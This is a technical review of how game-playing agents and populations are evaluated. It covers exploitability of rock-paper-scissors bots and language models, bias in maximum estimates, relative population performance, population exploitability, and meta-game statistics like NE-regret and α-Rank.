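| IocaineBot | bot | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | trained against the 43 bots | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
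| Biopic | bot | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| ContRM | online learning | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | language model | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | written by a language model | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| PhasenBott | bot | 232.2 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| RandBot | bot, uniformly random | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| RockBot | bot, always rock | −610.1 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.1 |

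PhasenBott has the third-highest population return of the 43 bots, but it comes seventh on the aggregate score because one opponent beats it by 111.7 points. RandBot, which does not try to win, comes 17th, ahead of 26 bots that do. Both positions depend on weighting the average and the worst case equally, and Lanctot and colleagues note that other purposes may call for other weights.

### How close the bots come to trained exploiters

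To check how much the list misses, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learners against each bot and recorded the highest payoff that any of them achieved. This payoff averaged 420.3 over the 43 bots. Within-population exploitability averaged 316.1, or 75.2% of that, and for most bots it was between 50% and 100% of the learners' figure. Training took millions of matches. Even at one million per learner, evaluating one bot would take 8 million matches, while playing it 1,000 times against each member of the list would take 43,000. Lanctot and colleagues judged the agreement good enough to rely mainly on within-population exploitability.

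However, 75.2% overstates how much of the bots' true exploitability the list finds, because the learners' 420.3 is a lower bound. PiBot, TextBot and DeBruijn81 each play a fixed sequence of moves, so an opponent that knows the sequence wins all 1,000 rounds. Their true exploitability is therefore 1,000, but their within-population exploitabilities are 81, 185 and 302. Using the true values for these three bots would raise the average within-population figure for all 43 bots from 316 to about 373.

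The weakest bots also inflate the ratio. Six bots, including RockBot and CopyBot, lose more than 925 of a possible 1,000 points to some member of the list, so no learner could do much better against them. For the other 37, within-population exploitability averages 207. The learners averaged 420.3 overall, so even if they won all 1,000 points from each of the six, they must have averaged at least 326 against the other 37. Within-population exploitability for those 37 is therefore at most 64% of what the learners achieved.

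### Agents that train on the list

PopRL, the best learning agent in the table, trains against the same 43 bots that later evaluate it. In each training match, it faces either one of the bots or another copy of the learner, which trains separately to find its weaknesses. PopRL also learns to recognise which opponent it is playing. It has a higher population return than IocaineBot but cannot beat IocaineBot or Greenberg in direct matches.

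Lanctot and colleagues measured how much a learner benefits from training against the same bots it is tested on, though they used a simpler learner than PopRL. When it trained against all 43 bots, its population return reached about 220. They then trained it against 33 bots and tested it against the other ten, repeating this for 50 different choices of the ten. Its average return against the held-out bots was 120 to 130, more than 40% lower. Training the learner to also predict its opponent's identity raised that average by about 11 to 16 points.

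Much of the learner's skill evidently carries over to new opponents. The same type of learner, trained only against a copy of itself, had a population return of just 16. The experiment measured only average payoffs, so it doesn't show how much the agent's worst result changes against unfamiliar bots.

The language models and ContRM had no such training. ContRM combines simple rules, such as repeating the opponent's last move, and continually shifts towards those that would have worked best. Chinchilla, a family of language models from Google DeepMind, predicted the opponent's next move from a description of the game and the moves so far, and the agent played the move that would beat it. The 70-billion-parameter version had an aggregate score of 155.2, compared with −212.9 for the 400-million-parameter version.

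Hennes and colleagues repeated this test with Gemma 3, a newer model family. Its 27-billion-parameter model came close to Chinchilla 70B in population return but was more exploitable. The smallest Gemma model, with 270 million parameters, had an aggregate score of 81.8, above the 33.2 of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

Hennes and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write complete programs to play the game. It wrote 20 in succession, each intended to beat a mixture of the earlier ones, and the researchers scored the final mixture. The best-scoring version of the method appears in the table. A program from another version had a population return of 238.3, between those of IocaineBot and PhasenBott. This program runs 32 predictors and gives far more weight to those that have been right recently.

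When Gemini received no information about its opponents, its programs still averaged 135.3 points a match. Their within-population exploitability was 614.2, a severe weakness that the average alone does not reveal. Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both date from 2025, and newer models may well do better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) tested models available in late 2025 at rock-paper-scissors, but it used 300-round matches against a different set of bots, so its results cannot be added to the table.

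Programs are more practical to evaluate this way because they run without the language model once it has written them, while a language model that plays directly has to make a prediction in every round. A thousand matches against each of the 43 bots would take 43 million predictions. Lanctot and colleagues played Chinchilla ten times against each bot, and Hennes and colleagues played Gemma 16 times, which still took 688,000 predictions for each model.

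With so few matches, a bot can look like the strongest exploiter by chance. PredBot beat Gemma 3 27B by an average of 67.2 points, and HalBot beat it by 55.9. If the scores vary about as much as they do in random play, each average has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the 11.3-point difference could easily be luck.

### Why the highest average is too high

Errors in the individual averages bias the maximum upward. Suppose two opponents each have a true average of 0 against an agent, and their estimates are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher estimate is 1 unless both are −1, so it is 1 three times in four and averages 0.5. The maximum is biased even though neither estimate is, because it tends to pick whichever opponent was luckiest.

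A reported score can therefore exceed the agent's true exploitability, even though the exact restricted exploitability cannot. For example, Lanctot and colleagues report a within-population exploitability of 9.31 for a uniformly random player, whose true exploitability is exactly 0.

This error is about as large as chance would produce. Lanctot and colleagues averaged each bot's results over its 50 most recent evaluations. If each evaluation was a single match, with a standard deviation of 26 points, the averages had a standard error of 26/√50, or about 3.7. The largest of 43 independent errors is on average about 2.2 standard errors above zero, or 8 points. They also attribute the result to noise in the maximum, and suggest that the bots' random number generators may have contributed. If a generator restarts from the same seed, two matches can be identical, and the second adds no information.

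RandBot, which also plays uniformly at random, had 1,000 matches against each bot rather than 50 evaluations. The same calculation predicts a bias of about 1.8 points for RandBot, and its reported exploitability is 1.2. The paper therefore reports two aggregate scores for the same strategy, −9.3 and −1.0, and most of the difference comes from the number of matches.

This can mislead readers who compare agents across tables. One of Lanctot and colleagues' learners uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each move has worked in each situation. With a memory of ten rounds, it had a population return of −0.5 and a within-population exploitability of 8.6, for an aggregate score of −9.1. Hennes and colleagues describe its exploitability as very low and note that its aggregate score is worse than RandBot's. But the uniform player had an aggregate score of −9.3 under the procedure Lanctot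 and colleagues used for Q-learning, so the learner was probably playing almost at random. It trained for at most about a billion rounds, too few to encounter most of the 3.5 billion possible ten-round histories.

The bias is largest when many opponents are nearly tied for the maximum, as they are against a random player. It almost disappears when one opponent is far ahead of the rest, because luck then rarely changes which one has the highest average. RockBot's score of 1,000 is not inflated. The bias matters most for agents that are hard to exploit, because a few points can make up most of their score.

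### Choosing the exploiter and scoring it separately

The standard remedy is to play one set of matches to find the member with the highest average, then play that member against the agent again and report only the new average. The luck that helped the member win the first comparison does not affect the new average. Against a uniformly random agent, the new average is as likely to be below 0 as above it.

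The reported figure is then an unbiased estimate of what one opponent earns, and those earnings cannot exceed the agent's exploitability. If the first set of matches leads the evaluator to pick the wrong member, the estimate will tend to be too low, which makes it a conservative basis for claiming that an agent is weak.

Splitting the matches can also save most of them. The second step involves a single opponent and needs protection only against an overestimate, so the requirement falls to

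m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(1/δ),

which is about 2,400 matches for ε = δ = 0.05. With 100 matches per opponent to choose among the 43, the total is about 6,700 instead of 256,000. The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the chosen opponent earns at least the reported average minus 0.05, but a better opponent may have gone unnoticed in the first 100 matches.

The second set of matches must not be used for selection. An evaluator who repeats the procedure ten times and publishes the highest result reintroduces the bias, as does one who trains eight exploiters and keeps the highest score without replaying the winner. Fresh matches also cannot correct for differences between training runs, so the evaluator needs agents trained from several random seeds.

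### Spending matches where they matter

An evaluator who wants a close estimate of the maximum, rather than a lower bound, can still play fewer matches against opponents that are clearly not the best. With payoffs again between −1 and 1, the evaluator can rule out an opponent that earns 0.5 less than the best once both averages are accurate to within 0.25. By the original formula, this takes about 240 matches instead of 6,000. In practice it takes somewhat more, because checking the results repeatedly increases the chance of a misleading result.

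*Bounding Regret in Empirical Games* (Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in an algorithm that estimates the most a player could gain by changing strategy. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the gain from each alternative strategy, with a margin of error. At every step it selects the alternative whose gain could be the highest, given its margin, and runs the simulation that would narrow that margin the most. It stops when the margin is small enough.

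The algorithm saves many simulations because it only has to estimate the highest payoff, without identifying which alternative earns it. If two opponents earn 0.300 and 0.301, finding out which is better requires detecting a difference of 0.001. An evaluator who only needs the maximum to within an interval of 0.05 can ignore that difference and needs roughly 1/2,500 as many matches for that comparison. In tests with 20 alternatives, Jecmen and colleagues' algorithm reached the required accuracy with fewer samples than methods that sample every alternative equally or try to identify the best one. It also needed fewer samples in a stock-market simulator, where each run of the algorithm took about six hours.

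The number of matches rises much faster when researchers want results for every pair of agents. The 43 bots form 903 pairs, so 1,000 matches per pair take 903,000 matches, and doubling the number of bots roughly quadruples this. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, reduce the computation by simulating only some pairs and training a model to predict the rest. Their games have an attacker and a defender, each with its own list of strategies, and the goal is to find an equilibrium between mixtures of these strategies.

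They prioritize pairs that the equilibrium is likely to use and whose predicted payoffs are uncertain. To find these pairs, they solve many versions of the table, each with different plausible values for the missing payoffs, and see which strategies keep appearing in the solutions. They also choose some pairs at random, because two strategies that the model treats as similar can have very different payoffs.

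Errors in the predicted payoffs provably do not affect either player's regret within the table if every strategy has been simulated against all the opposing strategies that the equilibrium uses. If each side has 43 strategies and the equilibrium uses five from each, this requires simulating 405 of the 1,849 payoffs. In tests on three synthetic games, error bounds based on the same reasoning were four to six times tighter than the standard bound, which depends on the worst error anywhere in the table.

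The method helps most when the lists grow over time, since payoffs from earlier rounds still train the model. Lanier and colleagues found that an older search method did better with a fixed list and few simulations. The method also does not reduce the number of simulations needed to measure a single agent's restricted exploitability. The theorem there requires a simulated payoff for every member of the list against the agent, and a member with a low predicted payoff may be the strongest exploiter.

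## Comparing whole populations: relative population performance

Many training methods produce a population of agents instead of one, so comparing two methods means comparing two populations. Restricted exploitability measures one agent at a time. Comparing only the best agent from each population works if one agent is clearly the best, but in many games no agent is.

### Why single-agent scores mislead

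In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one move and loses to another, so all three average 0. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if every agent averages 0 over all possible opponents. An agent that wins more against some opponents must then lose more to others, and average scores cannot rank the agents.

Most games are neither purely cyclic nor purely transitive, but Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The transitive part rates each strategy by its average payoff. In the three-strategy game of Wang and colleagues, where a2 looked safer than a1 until a3 was added, the ratings are −1 for a1, −4/3 for a2 and 7/3 for a3. Subtracting the rating differences from the payoffs leaves a rock-paper-scissors game in which a2 beats a1, a3 beats a2 and a1 beats a3, each by 4/3. The match results show no cycle because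 a3's higher rating outweighs its loss to a1 in the cyclic part. The cyclic part is also why a2 beats a1 despite having a lower rating.

### The value of a game between two populations

Relative population performance, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose instead, gives each side the use of all its agents. Let the agents of population P be the rows of a table A and those of population Q the columns, with the row agent's average payoff in each cell. One player secretly picks an agent from P and the other picks one from Q, and both know the whole table. This is an ordinary zero-sum game, so it has a Nash equilibrium, in which the players pick their agents with probabilities p and q. The relative population performance of P against Q is the payoff at that equilibrium:

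v(P, Q) = pᵀAq = the sum of pᵢAᵢⱼqⱼ over all pairs of agents.

A positive value means that P has the advantage. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) describe v(P, Q) as a guarantee that some mixture of P earns at least that much against every mixture of Q. In their simplest example, P contains rock and paper while Q contains only scissors. The first player always picks rock, so v(P, Q) = 1, even though paper loses to scissors.

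Both sides have to mix if P contains rock and paper and Q contains paper and scissors:

| | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|
| **rock** | −1 | 1 |
| **paper** | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the first player picks rock with probability p and paper otherwise. That player's average payoff is −p against paper and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against scissors. The second player will choose whichever move makes this payoff lower, so the first player does best by making the two payoffs equal, which happens at p = 1/3 and guarantees an average of −1/3. By the same reasoning, the second player picks paper with probability 2/3, and the first player then averages −1/3 with either move, so v(P, Q) = −1/3.

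Filling in the table requires matches between every member of P and every member of Q, which is 1,600 pairings for two populations of 40. If sampling error leaves every entry within ε of its true value, v(P, Q) is also within ε of its true value, because changing each payoff by at most ε changes what either side can guarantee by at most ε.

### Three properties

Balduzzi and colleagues prove three properties of the measure. First, v(P, Q) does not depend on which equilibrium the evaluator finds, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same payoff.

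In a transitive game, the measure also reduces to comparing the best agents. Each population's highest-rated agent does at least as well as the rest of its population against every opponent, so both sides can pick that agent, and v(P, Q) is the difference between the two top ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues also state this formula for monotonic games, but in those games only its sign is guaranteed to be correct.

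The third property concerns a population's hull, the set of all mixtures of its members. If the hull of Q contains the hull of P, then v(P, Q) ≤ 0, and v(P, R) ≤ v(Q, R) for any third population R, because the player with Q can copy any mixture the player with P chooses. Adding even a weak agent therefore never lowers a population's relative performance, though it can lower an average over the population's members.

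### One family of measures

In a zero-sum game, a player can find an equilibrium strategy by maximising the worst-case payoff, so

v(P, Q) = max over mixtures of P of (min over members of Q of the payoff).

The exploitability measures in the earlier sections have the same form. If P contains a single agent π, there is nothing to maximise, and what remains is the least that π earns against any member of Q. This is minus the restricted exploitability of π. If Q contains every possible strategy, the result is minus the population exploitability of P, the amount that an unrestricted opponent gains against the best mixture P can form. With PopExpl(P) for that amount, the four cases are:

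| | Opponents from a list Q | All opponents |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent π** | −Expl_Q(π) | −Expl(π) |
| **Any mixture of P** | v(P, Q) | −PopExpl(P) |

Moving from a list of opponents to all opponents cannot raise the score, so −v(P, Q) is a lower bound on population exploitability, just as restricted exploitability is a lower bound on exploitability.

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) calls −PopExpl(P) population effectivity. The paper introduced it because researchers had been judging a population by the exploitability of its equilibrium mixture, which depends on the opponents in the table. Suppose one player has rock, paper and scissors while the other has only rock. At equilibrium the first player picks paper, which has an exploitability of 1, the same as the second player's rock. Population effectivity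 gives the first player a perfect score of 0, because that player has every move in the game and could mix them evenly.

They prove that for a single agent in a symmetric game, population effectivity is equivalent to exploitability. It equals minus half of exploitability as they define it, which adds up both players' gains. They also prove that adding members to a population never lowers its effectivity, and that if the game has a payoff table, finding the effectivity only requires solving another game, whose table has the population's members as rows and all the opponent's pure strategies as columns.

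The exploitability of the equilibrium mixture can rise when a population grows, as an example adapted from theirs shows. The population starts with one agent that plays rock half the time and paper half the time, so its exploitability is 1/2. A second agent that always plays paper then joins. Paper beats the first agent, so the equilibrium within the population is to play paper every time, which has an exploitability of 1. Population exploitability falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because the two agents can combine into a mixture of one-third rock and two-thirds paper.

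Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, derive population exploitability from relative population performance. For each player, they let the opponent use any population and record the best result it can achieve, then average the two results. They prove that this average equals the lowest exploitability of any pair of mixtures the two populations can form, and that it is zero exactly when the populations contain an equilibrium. Both papers use the abbreviation PE, but for quantities with opposite signs, so a higher PE is better in the 2021 paper and worse in the 2023 one.

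Both papers calculate the measure on a table of results among 888 agents from AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program. "All opponents" therefore means these agents and their mixtures, so the result is only a lower bound for StarCraft itself.

### The minimum-regret constrained profile

Wang and colleagues recommend judging populations by the minimum-regret constrained profile (MRCP), which Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman proposed in 2010. A profile assigns a strategy to each player, and the MRCP is the profile with the least total regret across players among those the populations can form, with regret measured against every strategy in the full game. Adding strategies never increases the MRCP's regret, which is zero exactly when the populations contain an equilibrium.

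These are also properties of population exploitability, and in two-player zero-sum games the two measures are closely related. Suppose the first player uses a mixture x from population P₁, the second uses a mixture y from P₂, and u(x, y) is the first player's payoff. Their regrets are

first player: max over x′ of u(x′, y) − u(x, y)

second player: u(x, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′).

When the two are added, u(x, y) cancels, which leaves

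max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′).

The first term depends only on y and the second only on x, so each can be minimised separately. The smallest first term is what an unrestricted opponent gains against the best mixture of P₂, which is PopExpl(P₂). Likewise, the smallest contribution from the second term is PopExpl(P₁). The regret of the MRCP is therefore PopExpl(P₁) + PopExpl(P₂). If the game favours one seat, the game's value raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum does not change.

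In the three-strategy game, the population of a1 and a2 has a population exploitability of 2, because every mixture that includes a2 loses more than 2 to a3. If both players have this population, the MRCP is for both to choose a1, and its regret is 4. This differs from the equilibrium of the two-strategy game, where both choose a2.

The derivation also simplifies the calculation, because in a two-player zero-sum game with a known payoff table, the search for an MRCP splits into two linear programs, which computers solve reliably. For games in general, the search is non-convex, as Wang and colleagues describe it, meaning that a method that makes small improvements can get stuck. They used an improved local search rather than linear programs, including in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. For five samples of five strategies, it found profiles with total regret between 0.19 and 0.40, while the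 equilibria of the sampled games had regrets between 0.39 and 0.78.

They also show that judging two populations by different mixtures can rank them wrongly. One training method responds to the equilibrium mixture of its current population, and another responds to the uniform mixture. Both start with strategy A and then find B, which wins 3 from A. Neither has yet found a third strategy, C, which wins 0.1 from A and 2 from B. The equilibrium mixture is pure B, with an exploitability of 2, and the uniform mixture has an exploitability of 1.5. Scoring each method by its own mixture therefore puts the second method ahead, although the two populations are identical. In the next step, the second method finds B again. The extra copy gives B more weight in the uniform mixture, which improves the method's score to about 1.37, but its population exploitability stays at about 1.22, which its population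 can achieve by playing B about 59% of the time. The first method finds C in the same step, and its population exploitability falls from 1.22 to 0 because C beats both other strategies.

### Ties between unequal populations

Relative population performance assumes that both sides choose their mixtures well, so it is a poor guide to how much a population would win from a weak opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point in a disc. The payoff between two agents is the product of their distances from the centre, multiplied by the sine of the angle between them. Three points evenly spaced on a circle around the centre play rock-paper-scissors, and the wins and losses are larger on a larger circle.

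Suppose the members of an outer trio win or lose 1 against one another, and an inner trio sits half as far from the centre. Members of the inner trio win or lose 1/4 against one another, and games between the trios are worth 1/2 unless they tie. An even mixture of either trio averages 0 against every opponent, so v is 0 between them. A single agent at the centre ties with everyone, so it also scores 0 against both trios. But if an opponent always plays the outer version of rock, the outer trio can win 1, the inner trio only 1/2, and the agent at the centre 0.

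The two trios tie when they face each other directly, but an evaluator can reveal the difference between them by choosing a different Q. If Q contains only the outer rock, the outer trio scores 1 and the inner trio scores 1/2. The outer trio also does at least as well as the inner one against every other population, because its hull contains the inner trio's.

Relative population performance is also 0 whenever both populations contain an equilibrium strategy, because each side can then guarantee itself at least 0. Among the 43 rock-paper-scissors bots, the uniformly random RandBot alone therefore ties with the whole population, even though Greenberg wins far more from weak opponents. The 43 bots also have a population exploitability of 0, which no new bot could improve. Balduzzi and colleagues note that adding a move that always forces a tie would make an equilibrium trivial to find in any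 game, while leaving many strategies and counter-strategies to discover.

### Cycles of populations and missing opponents

Beating one population does not imply beating another. With a single agent on each side, relative population performance is just the payoff between the two agents, so populations containing only rock, only paper and only scissors form the usual cycle. Larger populations can also form cycles. In the worked example, paper and scissors beat rock and paper by 1/3. By symmetry, scissors and rock beat paper and scissors, and rock and paper beat scissors and rock, by the same margin. Each pair lacks one move and has a population exploitability of 1/3. Population exploitability cannot produce such a cycle because it gives each population a single number, but measuring it requires an unrestricted opponent.

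A win over Q also gives no information about opponents outside Q, and testing against a shared list of opponents can fail to distinguish a useful new agent from a useless one. Yao and colleagues construct an example in which one player can play super-rock, super-paper and super-scissors in addition to the ordinary moves. Each super move works like its ordinary version, except that it beats that version instead of tying with it. The other player has only the ordinary moves, and the list of known opponents contains rock, paper and an even mixture of the two.

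Suppose the first player's population contains scissors, super-rock and super-paper. Super-paper beats everyone on the list, so the population already has the highest possible score of 1. Against an opponent who may also play scissors, the most it can guarantee is 1/5. Adding super-scissors raises this to 1/3, even though super-scissors appears to add nothing because it gets the same results as ordinary scissors against everyone on the list. An even mixture of rock and super-rock never does better than super-rock, and adding it leaves the guarantee at 1/5, even though it looks like a new kind of agent because no mixture of the existing agents can reproduce its results.

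The example shows that measures of diversity can mislead. Several training methods favour agents whose results against known opponents differ from those of the existing population, which enlarges what Balduzzi and colleagues call the gamescape. Yao and colleagues prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability. The third property of relative population performance concerns mixtures of strategies, and agents with identical results against a short list of opponents may be very different strategies.

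### The Blotto and Lotto experiments

Balduzzi and colleagues used relative population performance to compare four training methods in two games with strong cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Every fixed allocation loses to another one. The area with the most coins has at least four, so the other two have at most six between them. The opponent can give up the first area and outbid the allocation by one coin in each of the other two, using at most eight coins.

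In differentiable Lotto, players compete for nine customers at random points in a square. Each player divides one unit of resources among several servers and chooses where to place the servers. Customers go mostly to the nearest servers. Moving a server slightly changes the payoff only slightly, so agents can improve by following the gradient.

The simplest of the four methods was self-play. Two others trained each new agent against a mixture of the population so far, one using the uniform mixture and the other the equilibrium mixture. The fourth, rectified Nash response, trained each agent that the equilibrium uses against the agents it already beat or tied, to build on its strengths. Balduzzi and colleagues let each method train the same number of responses. They did not count the computation needed to fill in the payoff tables because the populations were fairly small. The Blotto results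 covered 1,000 games and the Lotto results 500.

Rectified Nash response had a positive score against each of the other three methods in both games, over a wide range of budgets. The uniform and equilibrium methods performed about equally well, and self-play did worst.

However, self-play normally outputs only its final agent, so this compared one agent with whole populations. By the formula for a single agent, self-play's score was minus the restricted exploitability of its last agent, while the other methods could use the best mixtures of their agents. Mixing is a large advantage in a game like Blotto, where every fixed allocation loses to some other. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every agent that self-play had produced, it still did worst in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto it slightly outperformed the uniform and equilibrium methods, so much of its apparent weakness there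 had come from discarding its earlier agents.

### Later comparisons

Liu, Marris and colleagues used relative population performance to test NeuPL, a method that stores a whole population in a single neural network. Their main test used running-with-scissors, a game in which two players explore a grid, collect rocks, paper and scissors, and then compare what they have gathered. Each player sees only part of the grid and has to infer what the other is collecting. In runs that differed only in the maximum population size, larger populations were harder for the other populations to exploit, but raising the limit above eight made little difference.

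They also compared a NeuPL population of up to eight agents with eight-agent populations from policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a family of methods that repeatedly train a new agent against a mixture of the existing ones. NeuPL's population performed better even when the PSRO populations had received twice as much training. A 2023 paper on JiangJun, a program for Chinese chess, also reported relative population performance.

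Estimating population exploitability requires an opponent from outside the populations being compared, and the result depends heavily on how well that opponent learns. Liu, Jia and colleagues make the estimate by freezing a population and training a growing set of opponents against it. They varied the amount of training per opponent in a game that combines a cycle with a reward for staying near certain points on a plane. With five training steps, the population from their own method had an estimated effectivity of 0.41, although the true value cannot be above 0 in a symmetric game. The estimate fell to −0.06 with 20 steps and −0.12 with 25. It was still falling when the experiment stopped, so the population may be more exploitable than the last estimate suggests.

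The same experiment shows how poorly an equilibrium mixture can represent a population. One population's equilibrium mixture had an exploitability of 0.41, but the best-trained opponents gained only about 0.13 against the population as a whole. In a much larger football simulation, Liu, Jia and colleagues reported goal differences against the built-in bots rather than trying to estimate effectivity, because a learned best response could be too inaccurate.

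*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses population exploitability both to choose new agents and to report results. The method trains several candidates, estimates the population exploitability with each one added, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. To make each estimate, it adjusts the population's mixture while training a learner to exploit it. The estimate can be too high if the mixture is poor, or too low if the learner is weak.

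Their largest test was 13-card Goofspiel, in which players bid cards simultaneously for a series of prizes. After 153.6 million steps of play, their method's estimated population exploitability was 0.046, compared with 0.132 for the best of 13 alternatives. Exact values would have taken too much computation, so these figures come from a longer run of the same kind of estimation.

The results give some idea of the error. True population exploitability cannot rise as a population grows, but the estimate for PSRO with a uniform mixture rose from 0.200 to 0.254 between two successive measurements, so at least one is off by 0.027 or more. The new method's lead of 0.086 is about three times that minimum error. Zhang and colleagues limit the method to two-player zero-sum games because population exploitability is harder to compute when there are more players or their interests partly coincide.

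## Meta-games among trained agents

In a meta-game, or empirical game, each player picks an agent from a payoff table. Researchers use meta-games to rate individual agents and compare populations. The equilibrium of a meta-game indicates which agents matter when every player picks well, and several common statistics rate agents by their results against it. An agent can get the best possible rating and still lose every match to another agent in the table.

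### Building and solving a meta-game

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for studying games that are too complex to write down but can be simulated. Wellman and colleagues trace the idea of limiting a game to a chosen set of strategies to a 2000 paper by Armantier and colleagues. William Walsh's 2001 dissertation used simulation to estimate the payoffs of bidding strategies in auctions that determine which firms form a supply chain. Wellman named the method in 2006. Many studies analysed programs that research groups had written, mostly independently, for the Trading Agent Competition, and one study helped explain the ruinous price cutting in the 2003 supply-chain tournament.

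The analysis has five steps:

1. Choose a finite set of agents, X.
2. Simulate many matches for every pairing, or for every combination if the game has more than two players.
3. Average the results and enter them in a payoff table.
4. Find an equilibrium of the table, which is often a mixture of several agents.
5. Calculate statistics for each agent from the table and the equilibrium.

Let Γ be the full game and Γ_X the restricted game, in which players may choose only agents in X. At an equilibrium σ\* of Γ_X, no player can gain by switching to another agent in X, but a player in Γ might still gain by switching to a strategy outside X.

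### What each statistic measures

The simplest statistic is the uniform score, an agent's average payoff against a randomly chosen member of the table. It gives a hopeless opponent as much weight as a strong one. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman proposed NE-regret in 2007 to concentrate on opponents that a rational player might choose:

NE-regret(π) = max over π′ in X of u(π′, σ\*) − u(π, σ\*).

An agent's regret is how much less it earns against the equilibrium mixture than the best agent in the table does. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, add that if there is reason to expect opponents with particular flaws, it makes sense to measure regret against those opponents instead.

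A table can have several equilibria, and an agent's NE-regret depends on which one the evaluator uses. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly over the agents. An agent's Nash average is its payoff against this equilibrium. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the best agent earns 0 against an equilibrium, so the Nash average is NE-regret with the sign reversed.

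*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks agents with a model of evolution instead of an equilibrium. In a symmetric two-player game, the model starts with a population of m players who all use the same agent. One player switches to another agent at random, which then either spreads to the whole population or dies out. The parameter α controls how much the payoffs between the two agents affect the outcome. When α is large, an agent that beats the current one almost always takes over, and one that loses to it almost never does. If they tie, the new agent takes over with probability 1/m. An agent's score is the share of time that the population spends using it in the long run.

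A best-response graph has an arrow from each agent to the member of the table that earns the most against it. In a symmetric zero-sum game, that member's payoff against the agent is the agent's restricted exploitability, with X as the reference population.

| Statistic | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform score | How much does the agent earn against a random member of the table? |
| NE-regret | How much less than the best member does it earn against the equilibrium mixture? |
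| Nash average | How much does it earn against the equilibrium mixture with the highest entropy? |
| α-Rank score | How often would players use it if they kept switching to agents that beat the current one? |
| Best-response graph | Which member earns the most against it? |

α-Rank always gives a unique score and also works for games with more players or partly shared interests. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied it to 56 checkpoints of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. The last checkpoint came first with a score of 0.39, but one from 86.4% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones.

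### Why NE-regret is not exploitability

In the meta-game of rock, paper and scissors, each strategy earns 0 against the equilibrium mixture, so rock has an NE-regret of 0. But rock's exploitability is 1, because paper always beats it.

The two measures use different opponents. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent's NE-regret is the amount that the equilibrium mixture wins from it, and a mixture cannot win more than its best member. This gives

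NE-regret(π) = u(σ\*, π) ≤ Expl_X(π) ≤ Expl(π).

A large NE-regret therefore proves that an agent is weak, but an NE-regret of 0 doesn't show that the agent is strong. Every agent played with positive probability at equilibrium has an NE-regret of 0, since a player at equilibrium mixes only among agents that earn the highest available payoff.

Real programs can have the same problem. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues give results for the Go program Zen and two reduced versions of AlphaGo, one with only its value network, which judges positions, and one with only its policy network, which suggests moves. The value version won 70% of its games against the policy version, the policy version won all of its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% against the value version. With the share of wins minus the share of losses as the payoff, and 0 for a program against itself, the statistics are:

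| Program | Uniform score | Weight in equilibrium | NE-regret | α-Rank score | Best response and its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, value network | 0.07 | 62.5% | 0 | 1/3 | Zen, 0.2 |
| AlphaGo, policy network | 0.20 | 12.5% | 0 | 1/3 | value version, 0.4 |
| Zen | −0.27 | 25% | 0 | 1/3 | policy version, 1.0 |

Zen has a perfect NE-regret and an equal share of the α-Rank score, but it loses every game to one of the other two programs. Only the last column shows this. The uniform score ranks the policy version first, although its restricted exploitability is twice that of the value version.

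### What duplicate agents do

Duplicates change an agent's average payoff but not its restricted exploitability, as the earlier example with two copies of scissors showed. The same example shows how the other statistics respond:

| Statistic | Rock | Paper | Each copy of scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform score | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Weight in highest-entropy equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| NE-regret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
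| α-Rank score, large α | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Restricted exploitability | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Like the uniform score, α-Rank now favours rock. Either copy of scissors can now replace a population that uses paper, so that population disappears twice as fast as before, while only paper can still replace rock. In the best-response graph, the two copies tie as the best response to paper, and small payoff errors determine which one the arrow points to.

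When scissors is duplicated, the equilibrium splits its weight between the copies, and NE-regret does not change. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues make this a central argument for Nash averaging, because evaluators could include every agent they have without first deciding which are redundant. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested several rating algorithms on eight agents and then on the same eight plus eight near-copies. Ranking errors generally rose, although the algorithms also had twice as many agents to rank.

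Choosing the highest-entropy equilibrium makes the rating unique in a symmetric zero-sum game. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a short proof. Any mixture of two equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy. Two different equilibrium strategies therefore can't tie for the highest entropy, because an even mixture of them would have higher entropy than either.

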